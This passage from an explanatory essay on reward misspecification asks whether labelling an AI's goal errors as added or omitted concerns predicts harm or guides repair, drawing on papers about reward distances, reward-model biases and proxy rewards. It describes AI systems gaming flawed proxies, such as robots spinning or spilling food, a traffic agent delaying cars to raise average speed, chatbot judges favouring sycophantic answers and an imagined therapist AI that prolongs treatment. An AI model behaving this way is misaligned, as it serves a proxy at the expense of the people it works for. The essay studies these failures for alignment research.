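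EPIC does not account for how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and colleagues showed that a small EPIC distance therefore doesn't guarantee a small worst-case regret, which they define as the most true reward people can lose when an agent changes its policy to do better by the other reward function. STARC distances also ignore changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes one version, which replaces each reward function with its smallest equivalent, scales the two to the same length and halves the distance between them.

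Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance between two reward functions guarantees a small worst-case regret and that a large distance guarantees a large one. Any other measure with both properties can differ from theirs only by constant factors. Swapping the human's reward function with the AI's turns every added concern into an omitted one but leaves the distance unchanged. These distances therefore can't be used to tell added concerns from omitted ones, yet they put a bound on the harm, which the labels don't.

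These distances do depend on other choices. The assistant wants a, the user's pleasure, while the friends want a + b, her pleasure plus her prospects. We can correlate a with a + b and apply EPIC's final formula. If pleasure and prospects vary equally and independently, the distance is 0.38. If their correlation is 0.9, as it might be in training, the distance is only 0.11. If it is −0.9, as it might be once the assistant has found replies that please the user but harm her prospects, the distance is 0.62. So a small distance on training data may wrongly suggest that the distance will stay small under strong optimisation.

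STARC distances require a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Such a model is hard to provide for a conversation with a frightened user, and harder still for a society. Researchers may also have examples of only a few of the steps an agent could take, a problem that *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses.

Both methods also assume that the two reward functions apply to the same states. If an AI models the world with states that people don't recognise, someone has to translate them into human terms before measuring the distance, and de Blanc's corridor example shows that translation can change a goal. Reward distances therefore remove the need for a list of concerns, but they don't solve the problem of ontology mismatch.

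### Mistaking means for ends

Two recent theorems about flawed goals also don't use the labels. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider an AI that uses a person's choices to learn what she wants. If she picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them but eat them for her health. If the AI wrongly concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

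An example with three states shows how serious such mistakes can be. In the common state, the reward is 0 and attempts to leave rarely succeed. A successful attempt takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can either stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 1,000 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1 per cent of the time. An agent that always moves on gets an average reward of about 9.8 per step. Now suppose a proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 50, because being there is a sign of progress. Under the proxy, always moving on gets about 10.3 per step and staying in the intermediate state gets 50, so the agent stays there for ever. People get −1 per step, the worst possible average.

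Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a proxy that, after rescaling, equals (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward of each state and V is the state's value, which reflects the rewards a good policy would go on to collect from there. They prove that however small the degree of conflation, β, the proxy leads to the worst possible result if M is large enough and leaving the common state is hard enough.

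One could call the AI's interest in the intermediate state an added concern, since people want to be there only to reach the goal. One could also list the three states and say that people and the AI both care about the intermediate one, but the AI has the sign wrong. The theorem holds under either description because it depends on two facts about the world: the agent can't often return to the rewarding state, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state that normally leads there.

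In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A good therapist asks a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to value these short successes might keep arranging them indefinitely and never cure anyone, because a cured patient no longer provides them.

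The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to apply exactly to real systems. The examples suggest the mechanism is more general, but nobody has yet shown how general it is.

### How much information a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much an AI's goal must contain to be safe. It studies consequentialist goals, which judge an agent only by the outcome it produces. Its model has a set of outcomes, a true reward for each, and a proxy that an extremely capable agent maximises. The model has no attributes for an AI to add or omit.

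One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best outcome an agent could achieve without knowing anything about the world or what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, would probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the outcome if a capable agent pursued an arbitrary goal. Such an agent would probably rearrange the world in ways people would hate. A catastrophe is any outcome below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

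Under the main theorem, a proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward to avoid catastrophe. Here p is a capable agent's chance of achieving its target outcome when the target is the one it is most likely to achieve. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips, one with a probability of heads equal to the threshold and the other with a probability slightly above that average.

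The division by p is there because identifying one safe outcome isn't enough if the agent probably can't reach it, so the proxy has to identify many others. In the example of an agent that manages an energy grid's software, Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The minimum depends heavily on the assumed numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal would deliver about 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many digital photographs take up. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if arbitrary goals are far less likely than this to lead to a safe outcome, or if each particular outcome is much harder to achieve.

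The theorem also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real systems learn by finding similarities between outcomes, and according to the closeness argument, the central question is whether they find the right ones. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. They argue that knowing the groups might not help much, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

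They also prove that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Under a mild condition, for any number of bits above zero, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation with which an agent does better than one that knows nothing. A proxy that leads a very capable agent to catastrophe could therefore be useful to a weaker one, whether its errors are labelled as added or omitted values.

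## What the label predicts about finding and fixing the error

A label might help a developer choose a repair even if it can't predict how much harm an AI will do. The obvious way to fix an omitted concern is to add a feature or data about it, while the obvious way to fix an added concern is to break the false correlation from which the AI learned it. Repairs made inside a trained network can fit either label, but developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the features and data from which the AI learns its goal.

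### Leaving a variable out and putting one in

Statisticians treat these as different mistakes. A small regression illustrates the difference. Suppose the user's friends rate many outcomes, and each rating is the sum of her pleasure (*a*), her prospects (*b*) and some random noise. *a* and *b* have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A developer looks for the weighted sum that best fits the ratings.

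If the developer leaves out b, the estimated weight on a is about 1.9 instead of 1, because it includes the effect of the prospects that usually come with her pleasure. More ratings of the same kind only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. If the correlation later becomes −0.9, an extra point of pleasure will come with a rise of only 0.1 in the friends' ratings.

Now suppose the friends care only about a, but the developer includes b. The estimated weights are still right on average, 1 for a and 0 for b, but the developer needs about five times as many ratings to estimate the weight on a as precisely as it would without b. Collecting more ratings fixes this, and fewer are needed if they cover cases where a and b differ.

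This difference depends on a fixed list of variables. If the ratings are a + b, where a is her pleasure, and the developer's variables are a and s, where s is how things go for her overall, the best fit has a weight of 1 on s and 0 on a. Her pleasure is then the irrelevant variable, although it is relevant when the listed variables are a and b.

### A robot that asks about a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example from robotics of repairing an omission. In its experiments, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, guided by a short list of features such as its height above the table. When the arm passes over a laptop, a person pushes the arm away. The robot estimates how well its current features can explain the push. If they explain it well enough, the robot only changes their weights; otherwise, it asks the person to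 teach it a new feature.

The person teaches the robot a new feature by moving its arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network learns to output a number that falls along each path. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to set the weight.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The robot that learned the missing feature separately came closer to the true reward than one that used a standard method to learn the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. This held for every amount of data they tried, although the demonstrations contained more data points. Twelve volunteers, all with a technical background, then taught features to a simulated arm. These features had much smaller errors than untrained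 ones, and the difference in error from features taught by experts was not statistically significant.

The robot's test for a missing feature depends less on the list of features than most of the tests discussed so far. The robot checks whether any weighting of its current features explains the push, and the result is always the same for the lists (a, b) and (s, d), because every weighted sum of one pair is also a weighted sum of the other. But the test detects only one kind of omission. A robot that had a feature for the laptop but gave it no weight would also lack the concern, and it would need a new weight instead of a new feature.

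The researchers also ran into the opposite problem during the repair. The network had trouble learning from the robot's joint positions and gripper orientation together because the two were spuriously correlated, so they had to give it one or the other. They had also told the volunteers which feature to teach, whereas someone correcting a real robot has to work out what it is missing.

### Irrelevant features in learned rewards

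A reward model is a network that learns from people's preferences to score an AI's behaviour, so that the scores can train the AI. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how such models pick up irrelevant features. For three simulated robot tasks, they trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

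| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast-moving arms had done slightly better in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight, and spinning got a higher reward than reaching. Removing the irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved the robot's performance, as one would expect when the error is an added concern.

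This remedy failed in the feeding task, where the error involved a relevant feature. In training, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient's face, so getting closer to the mouth meant moving backwards. The reward model learned to favour moving backwards, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reward model did use the spoon's position, rather than an irrelevant feature, but it rewarded the direction of movement instead of closeness to the mouth.

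Tien and colleagues also hid information about the food from the reward model, and the robot's success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reward model's weight on the distance between spoon and mouth was now too large, like the weight of 1.9 in the regression, and the model also rewarded a joint angle and some arm movements unrelated to feeding. A developer who inspected it might diagnose several added concerns and remove them, but the reward model would still lack the information about the food.

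The problem with the itch-scratching task was harder to diagnose. The reward model failed even with more data, a larger network, error-free preferences and no irrelevant features. It began to work well when the researchers added a single feature recording whether the robot had successfully scratched the itch. The model already had all the information it needed to work that feature out, so the addition supplied a useful concept rather than new facts about the task, even though it looks like the repair of an omission.

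### Biases in reward models for chatbots

Researchers usually describe the biases of reward models for chatbots as additions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this as a formula, with the learned reward as a weighted average of a response's true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to earn rewards in training. But the formula also fits errors that look like omissions. For example, the flattering assistant's utility is the average of s, which the friends want, and d, the gap between the user's pleasure and her prospects. When d is uncorrelated with s, it looks like a spurious feature.

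Experimenters can be sure that a bias is an addition if they put it there. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of some training responses, in one setting 40 per cent of them. A standard reward model trained on these responses was generally less accurate on ordinary examples than the models built to resist such biases. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) measures sycophancy by checking whether a chatbot's responses contain the same phrase. A fixed phrase is much easier to isolate than flattery, because a chatbot could drop the phrase and flatter people in other words.

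Most biases arise without anyone planting them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then to rewrite the results without it, to produce pairs meant to differ only in that feature. People compared 100 pairs for each feature, and the reward models' rankings differed from the majority's choice in 39.4 per cent of cases on average.

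To correct this, the researchers created new training examples that ranked an answer people had chosen above a rejected answer with one of the features exaggerated. The average rate of disagreement fell to 32.5 per cent. It fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length. It rose for sycophancy, from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent.

The rise was an overcorrection. Before the repair, these reward models had chosen the sycophantic answer less often than people did, so training them to dislike it moved them further from human preferences. Three commercial chatbots that the researchers used as judges had the opposite problem, choosing the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time when people chose it about half the time. "Sycophancy bias" would therefore suggest the wrong repair for one group of models and the right one for the other. (All of this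 takes the raters' choices as the standard, and raters may like flattery more than is good for them.)

### A penalty that moves the problem

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word). The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty had neither effect.

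One likely reason is that a length penalty discourages caveats, which makes answers sound more confident to the reward model. Longer answers also often contain more of what people want. A developer who treats the reward for length as an added concern and removes it may therefore remove the only proxy for an omitted concern.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. This is another version of "other things equal", so whether a feature counts as spurious depends on what else is listed. Length could be relevant at first but become spurious once useful detail is added to the list. They acknowledge that preference data alone can't fully identify which features are spurious.

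They also prove a limit on checking a repair by scoring the original and repaired reward models on a fixed set of responses. Even if the developer knows the true reward of every response, no such score can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifted the bias to another feature or overcorrected. The proof constructs four cases that have identical test results and differ only in the model the developer then trains. Training leads to a different outcome in each case.

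A published correction for length bias shows that a fixed test can be misleading. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them this bias was larger than their original one.

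Developers can avoid the problem by checking what the AI writes after training on the repaired reward, and by tracking features other than the one they meant to fix. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm that the repair had worked. Correctly labelling length as an added concern would not have provided that evidence.

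### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts errors differently. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different measure for the same concept, such as cars' average speed instead of their average commute time. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, such as speed on motorways but not on local streets.

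"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" describes experiments with nine flawed "proxy" rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, an Atari game and insulin treatment. Networks of very different sizes were trained on these proxies, and the larger ones often got more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward. The true reward fell with network size for five of the nine proxies, and the fall was sudden in four of them. In one traffic simulation, small networks let cars join a motorway. Larger ones held them on the slip road so that the more numerous cars already on the motorway could go faster. This raised the average speed, which was the proxy, but made the average commute longer.

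By this count, misweighting did harm in one of four cases, ontological errors did harm in three of four, and the single scope error did harm. Nine hand-picked examples are too few to show that the type of error predicts the damage. Also, one misweighted proxy counted here as harmless lowered the true reward when the network trained for longer.

The ontological class looks like a third kind of error beside addition and omission, but its four members have little in common.

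| Simulation | What the designer wants | What the proxy does | Did the true reward fall with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | short commutes, little acceleration | replaces commute time with speed | yes |
| COVID | low economic, health and political costs | leaves out political cost | yes |
| Atari | a high score | includes a penalty for shooting | no |
| Insulin | low total cost of treatment | replaces cost with health risk | yes |

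Leaving out political cost is simply an omission on the designer's own list, and the penalty for shooting is an addition. Only the traffic and insulin proxies replace one measure with another, though the traffic proxy gets a different label on another list.

Suppose ten cars each have to travel a kilometre (the speeds here are invented). If one car joins the motorway, all ten travel at 18 metres per second and take about 56 seconds. If the AI holds that car back to 1 metre per second, the other nine can travel at 22. The average speed rises to 19.9, but the average time also rises, to 141 seconds, because the slow car takes more than 16 minutes. If we treat each car's speed as a separate concern, the designer's and the AI's objectives both favour making every car faster, but the designer's gives far more weight to speeding up a slow car, so the AI has the right concerns with the wrong weights.

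The label suggests where to look for a repair. Someone who thinks the measure is wrong will try to record commute times, while someone who thinks the weights are wrong will give slow cars more weight. But if the second person chooses weights that reproduce the effect of delays on commute time, the two repairs are the same.

### Values tied to surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model attributes a user's choices to a value or to a superficial feature. The model gets 5, 20 or 40 examples in which the user picks one AI tool over another. The user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

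Across nine models from the Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 families, all since superseded, the prediction followed the value only 30 per cent of the time. Every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Showing more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent.

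The examples support both explanations equally well, so these predictions are not necessarily mistakes. Participants in the human checks learned the user's values or the features of the options in advance, so the checks don't show how people would resolve the ambiguity. The benchmark also tests how models interpret someone else's choices, not what the models themselves care about. But an AI that learned its own goal from examples like these would face the same ambiguity.

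Suppose an AI learned its goal this way and went by style when people wanted it to go by value. If we list value and style as separate features, the AI has omitted value and added style. We could instead score each as +1 or −1 and list their average and half their difference. People's utility is then the average plus half the difference, and the AI's is the average minus half the difference. Both utilities now include both features, but the AI's has the wrong sign on the second, which was zero for every option in training, so nothing in the data could have corrected the sign.

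The remedy is the same under either description. The AI needs examples in which the value and the style would lead to different choices and people follow the value. Each example shows that the value matters and that the style doesn't matter enough to override it.

The remedy could depend on a different distinction, between an AI that ignores the value completely and one that cares about it but cares about style more. The reversed pairs can't separate these cases, because both AIs would choose by style. Two options with the same style but different values would separate them, since an AI that ignored the value would have no preference. If the AI did ignore the value, a developer would also need to know whether it could recognise the value at all. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could match options to values accurately when told which values were involved, so their difficulty may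 be more in working out which value explains the choices.

### When the label guides the repair

The label was most useful to developers who controlled the list of features. Bobu and colleagues could add a feature because the robot's goal was an explicit weighted sum, and Tien and colleagues could delete joint speeds because they had chosen the reward model's inputs. A chatbot's reward model takes the whole text as input, so developers can't delete flattery from it or simply add a feature for the user's prospects.

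Developers also need a test that varies one feature while holding the others fixed. The pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* come close, and they showed that two groups of models erred in opposite directions on sycophancy. But in one pair about the benefits of exercise, only the longer answer recommends at least 30 minutes a day, so someone may prefer it for that advice rather than for its length.

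What a developer holds fixed can affect how well a repair works. A developer who thinks the flattering assistant omits the user's prospects might train it on pairs of replies that please her equally but differ in how well she fares. These pairs teach the assistant that her prospects matter, but not how much. A developer who thinks it has an added concern for the gap between her pleasure and her prospects might use pairs in which one reply is a point better for her pleasure and the other a point better for her prospects, and train the assistant to be indifferent between them. Because the assistant already values her pleasure, it learns to give her prospects the same weight. The second diagnosis leads to the more complete repair here, although both describe the same assistant.
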